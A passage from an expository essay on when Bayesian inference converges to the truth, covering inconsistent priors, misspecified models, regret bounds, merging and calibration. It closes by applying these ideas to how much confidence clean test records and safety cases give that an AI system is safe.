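This turns one problem with infinitely many outcomes into a series of problems about coins. The second fraction, for example, is the chance that a flock of at least two birds has exactly two, and every flock of two or more counts as a toss of that coin. Suppose 25 of 100 flocks are lone ravens and 19 of the other 75 are pairs. An inquirer with this prior estimates the first fraction at 26/102 and the second at 20/77, as Ursula would. Neither estimate depends on whether a large flock has four birds or forty. With Greta's prior, a flock of forty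 refutes hypotheses that are right about the small flocks.

Under mild conditions, an inquirer can choose her prior for the first few sizes almost as she likes and leave the rest to independent fractions. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) point out in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that there is therefore a consistent prior arbitrarily close to any prior. A Bayesian can keep her actual opinions and repair only the details of the tail, about which she probably had no firm view.

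The repair is easy to undo. Diaconis and Freedman found that a Dirichlet prior, a common kind of tail-free prior, can become inconsistent when mixed with a positive probability for one particular long-tailed hypothesis. Bayesians had dismissed Freedman's first examples of inconsistent priors as ones nobody would use, but Harold Jeffreys had recommended mixtures much like this one for testing hypotheses.

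### Measuring with unknown errors

In the best-known example in Diaconis and Freedman's paper, a statistician has repeated measurements of some quantity. Each reading is the true value plus an error. She knows neither the true value nor how the errors are distributed, and she assumes only that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely.

Unless we assume that the errors are symmetric around 0, no amount of data can determine the value being measured. A value of 10 with errors that average 0 can produce the same readings as a value of 9 with errors that average 1. Statisticians call such hypotheses non-identifiable, and Belot's coin, whose tosses reveal its bias but not its denomination, is a simple case. With symmetric errors, the readings do determine the value, and in Diaconis and Freedman's example both the mean and the median of the readings converge to it.

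The Bayesian in the example gives the value a normal prior. For the error distribution she uses a symmetric version of a Dirichlet prior based on the Cauchy curve, a bell-shaped curve that allows for very large errors. The statistician Siddhartha Dalal had proposed Dirichlet priors for this purpose. If the true errors follow a certain curve with three humps, the highest at zero, her estimate never settles, and in large samples it is about equally likely to be near a point above the true value or near a point the same distance below it.

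To see why, suppose that every error is either +2 or −2 and that she fits a Cauchy curve to the readings. If she centred the curve on the true value, every reading would be 2 away from the centre. If she centred it 1.73 too high, half the readings would be only 0.27 away and the other half 3.73 away. The Cauchy curve penalizes distant readings so lightly that the wrong centre fits better, by a factor of 1.25 per reading, or about five billion after 100 readings. A centre 1.73 too low fits equally well. She chooses between the two according to which error has been more common so far, and with random errors that keeps changing. Diaconis and Freedman smooth these two-valued errors into the three-humped curve and get the same result. They argue that the estimate converges if the error curve has a single peak.

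A Dirichlet prior gives probability one to discrete distributions, and the true curve is smooth, so a critic might say that this prior excluded the truth. Diaconis and Freedman reply that the curve is still in the prior's support. They add that a Dirichlet prior gives probability zero to every particular distribution, so one can always find some feature afterwards that sets a troublesome distribution apart.

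Their results also matter to Bayesians who regard probability as only a degree of belief. Under mild conditions, a prior is consistent if and only if every other Bayesian who models the same repeated experiment is certain that her forecasts will come to agree with those of the prior's holder. So if a prior is inconsistent, some other Bayesian could expect to go on disagreeing with its holder. Diaconis and Freedman also recommend a "what if" test, in which one invents data, works out the posterior, and reconsiders the prior if the result looks absurd. In Greta's case, 100 imaginary flocks would have been enough to reveal the problem with her prior.

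They agree that a statistician with a sharp prior should use it, and that failures to which it gives probability zero are then irrelevant. But in problems with infinitely many unknown quantities, people seldom have sharp opinions about all of them, and they usually fill in the rest of the prior for mathematical convenience. In these problems, they warn, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have."

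The same difficulty arises in predicting a response from an endless list of yes-or-no traits. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, average over models that use only the first few traits. If the prior within each model is a standard normal distribution, the estimates are consistent whatever the true relationship. If the prior is flat, they are usually inconsistent.

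### When every hypothesis is false

Paula and her friend considered only biases of 0.5 and 0.9 for a coin whose real bias was 0.7, and both became sure that it was fair. Robert Berk studied such cases in 1966. Under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the one whose likelihood falls behind that of the truth most slowly as data accumulate. In simple problems, enough data can outweigh a bad prior, but Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data generally does not fix a wrong model.

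The stated uncertainty can be wrong even when the estimate is right. Suppose a Bayesian assumes her readings have a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 2. Her estimate still converges to the true value, but her 95 per cent intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain the true value only about 67 per cent of the time, however many readings she takes. One remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the probability of the data to a power below 1, called a learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. In this example, a power of 1/4 makes the intervals the right width.

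Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested whether a Bayesian with a false model at least ends up with the best available hypothesis, as Berk's result might suggest. Their paper, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, uses linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. Their Bayesian averaged over models that used the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 predictors. Only the first four mattered, each with a weight of 0.1. All the models assumed the random noise in the outcome had the same variance everywhere.

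In one experiment that assumption was true, and the noise variance was 1/40. In the other, a fair coin decided whether each data point had noise with a variance of 1/20 or had all predictors and the outcome exactly zero. The overall noise variance was the same in both experiments, and the model with the right four weights was still the best available. The noiseless points even lay exactly on the line that the Bayesian was trying to learn.

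Over 30 runs of each experiment, the Bayesian did very well when the assumption was true. When it was false, she favoured models with too many predictors, predicted poorly, and expected her predictions to be better than they were. She eventually recovered, but much later when the models could use 100 predictors than when they could use 50. The extra predictors did her no harm when the assumption was true. Grünwald and van Ommen, who call their design "evilly chosen", infer but do not prove that she would never recover with unlimited predictors.

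This happens because many bad models can predict well when averaged together. Models with many predictors agree where every predictor is zero and disagree elsewhere. Their average therefore has little spread at those points, which are noiseless, and more spread at the others. The real data have the same pattern, but no single model does. Conditionalization shifts probability towards models that contribute to this average, even if each of them predicts the outcome badly. In the journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) report that the problem can arise whenever the best model has a prior probability below 1. In Greta's case, by contrast, a positive prior for the truth itself would have guaranteed success.

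Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses its learning rate by how well earlier data predict later data. It did slightly worse than ordinary updating when the assumption about noise was true and far better when it was false. Choosing the learning rate by Bayesian methods did not work. They acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot handle every problem that a false model causes.

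In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford prove that a Bayesian can fail permanently on a more artificial problem. They consider an infinite list of rules for sorting cases into two classes. Applying Bayes' theorem requires turning each rule into a probability model, usually by assuming that the rule is equally likely to err on every case. Grünwald and Langford construct a problem with some easy cases and some hard ones, in which the best rule errs 20 per cent of the time. The Bayesian's error rate can stay near 25.9 per cent however much data she sees. A competing method picks the rule with the lowest guaranteed bound on its errors, calculated from the rule's record and its prior probability. This method approaches the best available error rate in every problem of this kind.

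A Bayesian can blame the failure on the false model, because she would have succeeded if she had given the true distribution a positive probability. But someone who knows only which sorting rules are promising has no such distribution to start from. Grünwald and Langford leave open whether Bayesian inference is an incomplete account of learning or whether there is a better way to turn rules into probabilities.

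### Random samples in learning theory

Learning theorists also have to lower their standard when hypotheses concern chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method identifies the true hypothesis in chance if its chance of returning the right verdict approaches 1 as the sample grows, whatever the true chances are. The usual theory assumes that the observations are independent and have the same distribution. Statisticians call such a method consistent, so the two schools have nearly the same standard for questions about chances. Both judge a method by its chances of being right under each possible hypothesis, not by anyone's prior.

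Someone with a consistent prior may still never reach the right answer to a particular question. Suppose the question is whether a coin is exactly fair. If it is, Ursula's posterior concentrates around 1/2, but she always gives exactly 1/2 probability zero, so she never concludes that the coin is fair. Someone who averages Ursula's prior with Quentin's, with equal weight, eventually reaches the right verdict whatever the bias. After 50 heads in 100 tosses they are 89 per cent sure that the coin is fair, and after 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses they are nearly 99 per cent sure. If the coin has any other bias, their posterior concentrates around that bias and they reject fairness.

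Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly proved in 2017 exactly which sets of statistical hypotheses some method can identify in chance, a counterpart to the test for decidability in the limit. Learning theorists have also adapted for statistics the idea that a good method should not abandon the truth once it has found it. The encyclopedia's example of a failure is a test that has a 90 per cent chance of correctly showing that a vaccine works in a trial of 1,000 patients, but only an 80 per cent chance in a trial of 1,500. Commonly used tests are liable to such drops, but Genin showed in 2018 that in many situations a method can keep every drop below a chosen limit.

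## Which Bayesian guarantees do not depend on trusting the prior?

Most of the Bayesian guarantees described so far hold with probability one according to somebody's prior, so they do little to reassure a person who doubts that prior. A few Bayesian results avoid this problem because they hold on every data stream, as learning theorists require, or with high chance whichever hypothesis about the chances is true. These results are weaker than a guarantee of convergence to the truth about every hypothesis, but most of them also limit the size of the errors.

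### Losing little to the best forecaster

Suppose 100 forecasters each announce a probability that the next raven will be black, and Hannah doesn't know whom to trust. She gives each forecaster a weight of 1/100, forecasts with the weighted average, and updates the weights by conditionalization. Under the commonly used logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability p to the colour that occurred loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2, 0.15 bits for 0.9 and 3.32 bits for 0.1. The probability P that a forecaster gives to a whole record is the product of the probabilities she gave to the successive colours, so her total loss is log₂(1/P) bits.

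Hannah's probability for any record is the average of the forecasters' probabilities for it. The best forecaster contributes 1/100 of his probability to that average, and the other contributions can't be negative, so her probability is at least 1/100 of his. Her total loss therefore exceeds his by at most log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this derivation for any weights. A Bayesian who gives a forecaster weight w loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that forecaster.

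The limit is the same after ten ravens or a million, and it holds on every stream, as the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) emphasises. Hannah doesn't have to believe that any of the forecasters is right. But the guarantee only limits her loss relative to theirs. If a demon always shows her the colour she thinks less probable, she loses at least one bit per raven, and the guarantee then implies that all 100 forecasters have done nearly as badly or worse.

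The same argument covers an infinite list of forecasters. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) suggests giving forecaster number k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The Bayesian then loses at most about 20 bits more than the thousandth forecaster, however long the stream is.

Ursula, who spreads her credence evenly over all biases of a coin, gives no single bias a positive weight. All records of n tosses with k heads are equally probable under any fixed bias, so no bias can give any of them a probability above 1 divided by the number of such records. Ursula gives each of them exactly 1/(n + 1) times this limit. So on every stream, she still loses at most log₂(n + 1) bits more than the best bias, which is 13.3 bits after 10,000 tosses.

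For some uncountable sets of forecasters, no prior does this well. In Ryabko's example, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and a coin produces 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The set contains one forecaster for each stream that the coin would typically produce. He announces the coin's chances as long as the record matches his stream, and predicts 2 forever after the first mismatch. On his own stream he loses about 0.92 bits per observation. A Bayesian who spreads her weight over these forecasters also incurs this loss, since every forecaster whose stream still matches the record announces the coin's chances. She loses more as the total weight of those forecasters shrinks. On average over the coin's streams, she loses at least 1.84 bits per observation, more than the 1.58 bits she would lose by treating the three values as equally likely.

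A forecaster outside the set can use the coin's chances directly, with some provision for endless 2s, and do about as well as the best member on every stream. Ryabko argues that other standard ways of combining the set's forecasts also fail here, so the problem isn't limited to Bayesian methods. He also reports a positive result of his own, similar to Earman's conjecture. If some forecaster's average error vanishes whichever member of a set generates the data, then some Bayesian mixture of members has the same property.

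The limit of log₂(1/w), which statisticians call the regret bound, is also useful when one of the forecasters announces the true chances. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* shows that the mixture's forecasts then converge to the true chances, and gives a rate. Each time Hannah's forecast is off by 0.1 or more, she loses on average at least 0.029 bits more than the forecaster who knows the true chance. Her expected extra loss is at most 6.64 bits in total, so the expected number of such misses is at most 230.

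### Keeping hold of the truth

Misleading evidence can lower a Bayesian's credence in a true hypothesis, but the probability of a large drop is limited. Suppose the true hypothesis about the chances has prior probability w. For any d between 0 and 1, the chance that its posterior ever falls below d × w is at most d. If w is 0.1 and d is 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95 per cent chance of never falling below 0.005.

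To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each observation at odds that match the true chances. He divides all his money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the Bayesian's forecasts. His money then always equals the Bayesian's probability for the record so far divided by its true probability. By Bayes' rule, this is also the prior of the true hypothesis divided by its posterior. The odds are fair, so no plan for when to stop gives him an expected total above one dollar. If he plans to stop on reaching 20 dollars, his chance of getting there is therefore at most 1/20. The posterior can't fall below a twentieth of the prior unless he gets there, so the chance that it ever does is also at most 1/20.

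This limit on a gambler's success is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's 1939 work. It applies to Paula, whose credence that the coin was fair fell from 1/2 to about 1/1,575 after eighteen heads in twenty tosses. If the coin is fair, the chance that her credence ever falls that low is at most about 0.13 per cent. Someone who thinks her prior foolish can accept this bound, because it limits a chance and not a degree of belief.

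The bound doesn't imply that the posterior of the truth rises. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), who want to use such bounds to restrain AI systems, note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that this posterior may not approach 1 if the observations aren't independent and identically distributed. For example, suppose someone gives equal credence to a 0.5 and a 0.9 chance of heads on the first toss of a coin, and is certain that every later toss is fair. If the true chance is 0.5 and the first toss lands heads, her credence in the truth drops to 0.36 and stays there.

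*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) extends the bound to priors spread over a continuous range. Ursula can keep the set of biases whose posterior density is more than a twentieth of their prior density. Whatever the coin's real bias, the chance that it is ever missing from her set is at most 5 per cent. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the set runs from about 0.34 to 0.66. Her ordinary 95 per cent interval, from 0.40 to 0.60, is narrower but has no guarantee that covers all times at once.

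In one of the paper's examples, someone draws balls one by one, without replacement, from an urn holding 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that most of the balls are green. The only randomness is in the order of the draws. The prior is called a "working" prior because the guarantee holds even if the prior is very inaccurate, though a bad prior lengthens the list of possible counts not yet ruled out.

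When a hypothesis covers many different chances, the bound holds only on average over the prior, as *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) points out. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to a coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over all other chances of heads. If the true chance of heads is 0.51, "the coin is not fair" is true and has a prior of 1/2. If the bound applied directly, the posterior of this hypothesis would have at most a 10 per cent chance of ever falling below 0.05. But it has about a 45 per cent chance of being below 0.05 at the thousandth toss alone.

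Hypotheses about data streams behave in the same way. The ornithologist gave probability 1/2 to "every even-numbered raven is black" but probability 0 to the stream in which every raven is black, and she lost confidence in the hypothesis as black ravens accumulated. If she had given that stream probability 1/100, her credence in the hypothesis would never have fallen below 1/100 while she observed only black ravens.

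She might hope to add the missing possibility when someone suggests it. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism that allows this. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this proposal loses the usual guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, and they offer a different version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

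### Discrediting one of two forecasters

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions requires one prior to be absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and guarantees agreement only with probability one. Vladimir Vovk replaces both with a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each of two forecasters and bets at the odds they announce, without going into debt. If his money against a forecaster grows without limit, he has discredited that forecaster.

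Suppose Quentin always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and Bella always gives it 0.9. Vovk's 2008 paper on merging contains a strategy with the following effect on each toss.

| Toss | Money against Quentin is multiplied by | Money against Bella is multiplied by | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| tails | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Each bet is fair by the odds of the forecaster who accepts it. Yet the product of the sceptic's two sums grows by a quarter on every toss, whichever way the coin lands. After 100 tosses, he has at least 70,000 times his starting money against one of the forecasters. If half the tosses land heads, he discredits Bella. If 70 land heads, he has about 2,000 times his starting money against Quentin and 2.5 million times against Bella.

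Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, proves a similar result for opinions about the whole infinite future. On every stream, either the distance between the two forecasters' opinions approaches zero or the sceptic discredits at least one of them. If the opinions differ by more than some margin, they differ by nearly as much about some finite number of coming observations. The sceptic bets on those observations, waits for the results, and starts again. The forecasters don't have to follow any rule, including conditionalization.

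The distance between Ursula and Quentin stays at its maximum forever, so the theorem implies that the sceptic will discredit one of them. If the coin is balanced, the sceptic will discredit Ursula, even though her forecasts of the next toss are almost the same as Quentin's. A sceptic who bet against her using Quentin's probabilities would have about 80 units after 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

Vovk considers it a serious disadvantage that this theorem sets no time limit. For forecasts of the next observation, he gives an explicit bound. With two possible outcomes, the sceptic can ensure that the sum of the squared differences between the forecasts never exceeds the sum of the natural logarithms of his two capitals. If both capitals stay below 100, the forecasts can differ by 0.1 or more on no more than 921 occasions, whatever the stream.

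The theorem does not ensure that forecasters who agree are right. The sceptic's strategy exploits differences between their forecasts, so it gives him no bets against two people who share a false model, as Paula and her friend did. He would need a different strategy to discredit them both.

### Experts who pretend to know

Vovk's sceptic tests whatever forecasts he is given. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) ask whether a tester can catch an expert who knows nothing but wants to keep his reputation. The tester, Alice, announces in advance which finite records she will count against each opinion that the expert, Bob, might state. To be fair to honest experts, she chooses records whose total probability under that opinion is at most, say, 5 per cent. Bob then states an opinion about the whole stream.

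If Bob may state any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, which don't require countable additivity, he can choose an opinion at random in a way that gives him nearly a 95 per cent chance of passing any such test, whatever the stream turns out to be. The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities first, Bob could repeat them and pass with a 95 per cent chance. A minimax theorem implies that he can do almost as well by randomizing before Nature reveals anything.

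The result changes if Bob must state an opinion that merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it. All countably additive opinions meet this condition, and so do some others. Alice can then test Bob by finding, for each opinion, a number t such that the opinion gives a probability below 5 per cent to the first t ravens all being black. She rejects Bob if those ravens are all black. Savage's axioms imply that no single stream has positive probability, so such a number always exists for a countably additive opinion. Because Bob draws his opinion from a finite list, he fails whichever opinion he drew if the ravens stay black for long enough.

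Alice's test depends on countable additivity to rule out certain opinions. Without it, someone could be certain that a nonblack raven will appear while giving probability zero to every place where it could appear, and no number of black ravens would count against that opinion.

Even with the restriction, this test is very weak, because an ignorant Bob passes it unless the record begins with a long run of black ravens. If all opinions must be countably additive, there are tests that an ignorant expert fails on all but a meagre set of streams. Pomatto and his colleagues prove that these stronger tests don't extend to every opinion that merges in the required way. Alice can test any honest opinion much more easily, by choosing an event it makes improbable and seeing whether it happens.

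### Calibration

People often judge forecasters by their calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, and similarly for other figures. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a Bayesian who learns each day's weather before making her next forecast is certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. She is also certain of this for any selection of days, such as those after a rainy day, as long as whoever selects them decides on each day before seeing its weather. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that a Bayesian who doesn't learn the outcomes between forecasts need not expect to be well calibrated.

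Dawid found his theorem disturbing. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. By her own probabilities, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeded her figure on 80 per cent of a thousand days, most people would conclude that she guesses too low. She can't draw this conclusion, because her forecasts already take the whole record into account. Dawid thought she should treat her probabilities as tentatively as she would a computer's and replace them when they predict badly, although this breaks the Bayesian rules.

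Joseph Kadane replied that no finite run of days contradicts a claim about the limit, and that the forecaster's prior settles how she would respond to every possible record. This is correct, but it assumes that she has such a prior. Kadane himself says that nobody could state one in practice, because it would have to anticipate every future discovery about the weather.

According to Dawid, if a forecaster's model contains the true chances and her prior has full support, her forecasts will usually be well calibrated with chance one. But Oakes (1985) showed that no forecaster is calibrated on every stream. In a simple version of the argument, Nature makes the next raven black if the forecaster gave black a probability below 1/2, and nonblack otherwise, much like Putnam's computable demon. Against Ursula, this again produces an alternating stream, on which the raven is nonblack whenever she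 gives black a probability of 1/2 and black whenever she gives it slightly less.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proves that every forecaster fails to be calibrated on typical streams, in the topological sense. His test compares forecasts with results on only two groups of days, those with forecasts of at least 1/2 and those with lower ones. In the Banach–Mazur game, the second player follows Nature's rule on each turn until the average error in one of the groups is at least 1/4. There are only countably many computable forecasters, so on typical streams all of them fail at once. Belot considers this worse than Freedman's problem, where some priors are consistent whatever the truth, because here "*every* prior is under a cloud."

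The usual doubts about topological size apply, but the failure on some streams does not depend on size. The regret bound still holds on those streams because it only compares forecasters with one another. On the alternating stream, Ursula loses about one bit per raven, hardly more than the best fixed bias loses. If she gave 1/100 weight to a forecaster who predicts the alternation, she would lose at most 6.64 bits in total on that stream, but she would still fail on some other stream.

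Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be almost sure of staying calibrated on every stream, if Nature has to choose each bird's colour before seeing the forecast. She needs no knowledge of ravens to do so, which makes calibration a poor test of expertise. Someone who gives black a probability of 1/2 every time is also perfectly calibrated on the alternating stream, where a better forecaster would be right about every bird.

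### Good forecasts and a false verdict

None of these bounds settles a hypothesis about the infinite future, even for a Bayesian who forecasts extremely well. Clara, for example, became more and more confident that only finitely many ravens are nonblack, even though a nonblack raven appeared at every square position.

After 10,000 ravens, Clara's total loss is almost exactly 100 bits, one for each square number, compared with 10,000 bits for someone who treats every raven as a coin toss. Her average loss per raven approaches zero, but her verdict stays false. At each square, she thinks the pattern is equally likely to continue or to have ended, and when it continues, she still expects it to end later.

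The regret bound holds throughout, since her loss is far smaller than the coin's. Ville's inequality does not protect her either, because she gave the actual stream no weight, even though she gave "infinitely many ravens are nonblack" a probability of 1/2.

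## What does a record of safe behaviour do for credence that an AI system is safe?

A developer who tests an AI system before releasing it is in much the same position as the ornithologist. "This system never does X", where X might be explaining how to make a nerve agent, is a refutable hypothesis like "all ravens are black", so the bold method of answering "never" until an instance of X turns up reaches the truth on every data stream. This guarantee helps the developer little, because the stream continues after release, and the observation that corrects a mistaken "never" may be the accident she wanted the tests to prevent. She has to decide how confident to be while the record is still short and contains no instance of X.

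### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose the system passes 10,000 tests, and every test and every later use has the same independent chance of failure. Ursula, who spread her credence evenly over all the biases of a coin, does the same with the system's failure rate. After n tests without a failure, the formula she used for ravens, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), gives the probability that the next m uses will also be free of failures. For the next million uses, that probability is 10,001/1,010,001, or about 1 per cent. She gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the system never fails, as she did to "all ravens are black".

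Irene gives probability 0.1 to a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 0.9 evenly, as Ursula does. A clean record is certain if the rate is zero but has a probability of only 1/10,001 under the even spread. The tests multiply her odds on a zero rate by 10,001, raising her probability for it from 0.1 to 0.999. She also gives probability 0.999 to the next million uses being clean.

Jonas also gives credence 0.1 to a failure rate of zero, but he thinks that if the system can fail at all, it fails about once in a million uses. Such a system would have about a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so the clean record hardly raises his credence that the rate is zero.

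| After 10,000 clean tests | Next use is clean | Next million uses are clean | System never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ursula | 99.99% | 1% | 0 |
| Irene | 99.99999% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Jonas | 99.9999% | 43% | 10% |

All three are coherent and have seen the same evidence. They agree closely on the probability that the next use will be safe, but hardly at all on the probability that the system will be safe across a million users.

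Ursula's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Irene's, so by Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, Ursula is certain that they will come to agree about everything. She is also certain that the system will eventually fail, and the first failure would rule out Irene's zero rate and leave them with identical opinions. The theorem gives Irene no such guarantee, because she gives probability 0.1 to a stream without failures, on which they would stay as far apart as possible about "never fails".

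While the record stays clean, only weak merging of their forecasts is guaranteed, and that takes a long time here. Ursula needs about 99 million clean tests before she is 99 per cent confident that the next million will be clean. If she moved a millionth of her credence to a zero failure rate, the theorem would guarantee full agreement on the clean stream too. But her probability that the system never fails would be only 1 per cent after 10,000 clean tests, and would take about another 99 million to reach 99 per cent.

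### Failure-free hours

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in the systems of a civil airliner. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds.

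Suppose software has run for t₀ hours without failing. If an assessor has no prior opinion about its failure rate, her probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is almost exactly Ursula's formula. This gives even odds that the software will last as long again, so an assessor who wants even odds of another billion hours must observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. She could divide the testing among many copies, but few projects can afford that much.

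A stronger prior would reduce the testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on the prior. In one of their examples, an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must have roughly that much confidence before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a prior this strong needs a scientific foundation, and they look for one in the other evidence that engineers have.

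The developer's past successes are an obvious source of evidence. If the assessor began with no opinion of the development method, Ursula's rule for the next toss of a coin applies. If all ten previous products were sufficiently reliable, the probability that the next will be too is 11/12, far below the confidence that an airliner needs. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance between programs. Combining a good development record with a long test without failures helps, but in their judgement not dramatically.

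When a system is repaired during testing, its reliability can grow more slowly than its total testing time. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after the fortieth failure, and 70 times after the 130th. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. A repair may also introduce a new fault, which makes the earlier record weaker evidence. The same caution applies when a developer retrains an AI model after every bad result and then adds up all the tests that earlier versions passed.

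### Reasoning from the worst prior

Irene's and Jonas's priors both assign a 10 per cent chance to the system being unable to fail. An evaluator willing to commit only to that has no reason to choose between them. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the same field of software reliability, doesn't require her to choose. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes it as considering every prior that satisfies the evaluator's stated commitments and reporting the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them supports.

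Suppose a system has passed 10,000 tests without a failure. The prior that then gives the lowest probability of a million further uses without failure puts the uncommitted 0.9 on a failure rate of about seven in a million. A system with that rate has a 93 per cent chance of passing all the tests but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through the million uses. With this prior, the tests raise the probability of a clean million only from 10 per cent to 10.7 per cent. Irene's 99.9 per cent depended on her assumption that a faulty system would probably fail often enough to show up in 10,000 tests.

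A stronger prior commitment raises the worst-case probability, though the tests again add little. If the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most one in ten million, the worst-case probability of a million uses without failure is 81.4 per cent before the tests and 81.9 per cent after them.

Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out such worst cases for failures that occur independently, and how they change as the clean record grows. With the 10 per cent commitment, an evaluator needs about 110 million clean tests before the worst-case probability of a clean next million reaches 99 per cent. That is close to Ursula's figure, although Ursula thinks a failure certain and this evaluator doesn't. The worst-case probability that the system never fails, however, stays at 10 per cent however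 many tests it passes, because for any number of tests some prior puts the other 0.9 on a failure rate too small for them to reveal. If the system never failed, an evaluator with any one of these priors would eventually converge to the truth, but no single number of tests would be enough for all of them.

The method protects an evaluator from accidentally optimistic details in her prior. It doesn't protect her from a false commitment, and she still has to specify how the tests relate to one another. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each in 100 wordings, and the system always responds the same way to every wording of a scenario. Irene has then seen the equivalent of 100 tests, and her probability that the failure rate is zero should be 92 per cent.

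### Confidence in the argument

Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to borrow from this tradition by writing safety cases, which other safety-critical industries have long used. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a reader of such a case should be. They used part of a published template arguing that a developer could take a model offline within seven days of the first new kind of AI-enabled attack. This requires the developer to detect the attack through monitoring within a day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within one more.

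Counting its supporting assumptions, the fragment has seven parts, and the conclusion requires all of them. Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities of the parts in two ways. The first multiplies them, which is right if the parts are independent. The second adds up the probabilities that each part is false and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower limit whether or not the parts are independent. With illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the first method gives the conclusion a probability of about 0.17, and the second gives a lower limit of zero. To reach 95 per cent by either method, an assessor must be about 99.3 per cent sure of every part.

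They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future attackers, and the fragment is a small part of a full case. They also point out that, perversely, an author who makes a case more thorough by stating another assumption lowers its score. The calculation is still useful to Irene, whose 99.9 per cent assumes that tests and later uses have the same chance of failure. If she is only 95 per cent sure of this, she can vouch for no more than about 95 per cent, and further clean tests will not raise that limit.

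### Predicting failures that nobody has seen

Recording only pass or fail loses information when a system's responses vary at random. A model might refuse a dangerous request the one time a tester tries it, yet comply once in every thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each test query would elicit a given bad output, and used the riskiest queries to predict what would happen at larger scale.

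The prediction relies on a regularity in the largest of these probabilities. Suppose that the riskiest one in a hundred queries elicits the output with a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest one in a thousand with a probability of one in ten thousand. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, and under the regularity it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should elicit the output about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent of the time. An evaluator could predict this without having seen the model produce the output.

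When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the greatest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried for this kind of forecast, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third of forecasts were too low. Theorems make the regularity plausible for many kinds of distribution, but it remains an assumption about rates that nobody has observed, as Jonas's once-in-a-million was. Unlike his, it can be checked, at least up to the largest sample one can test, but a forecast for billions of queries is an extrapolation. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

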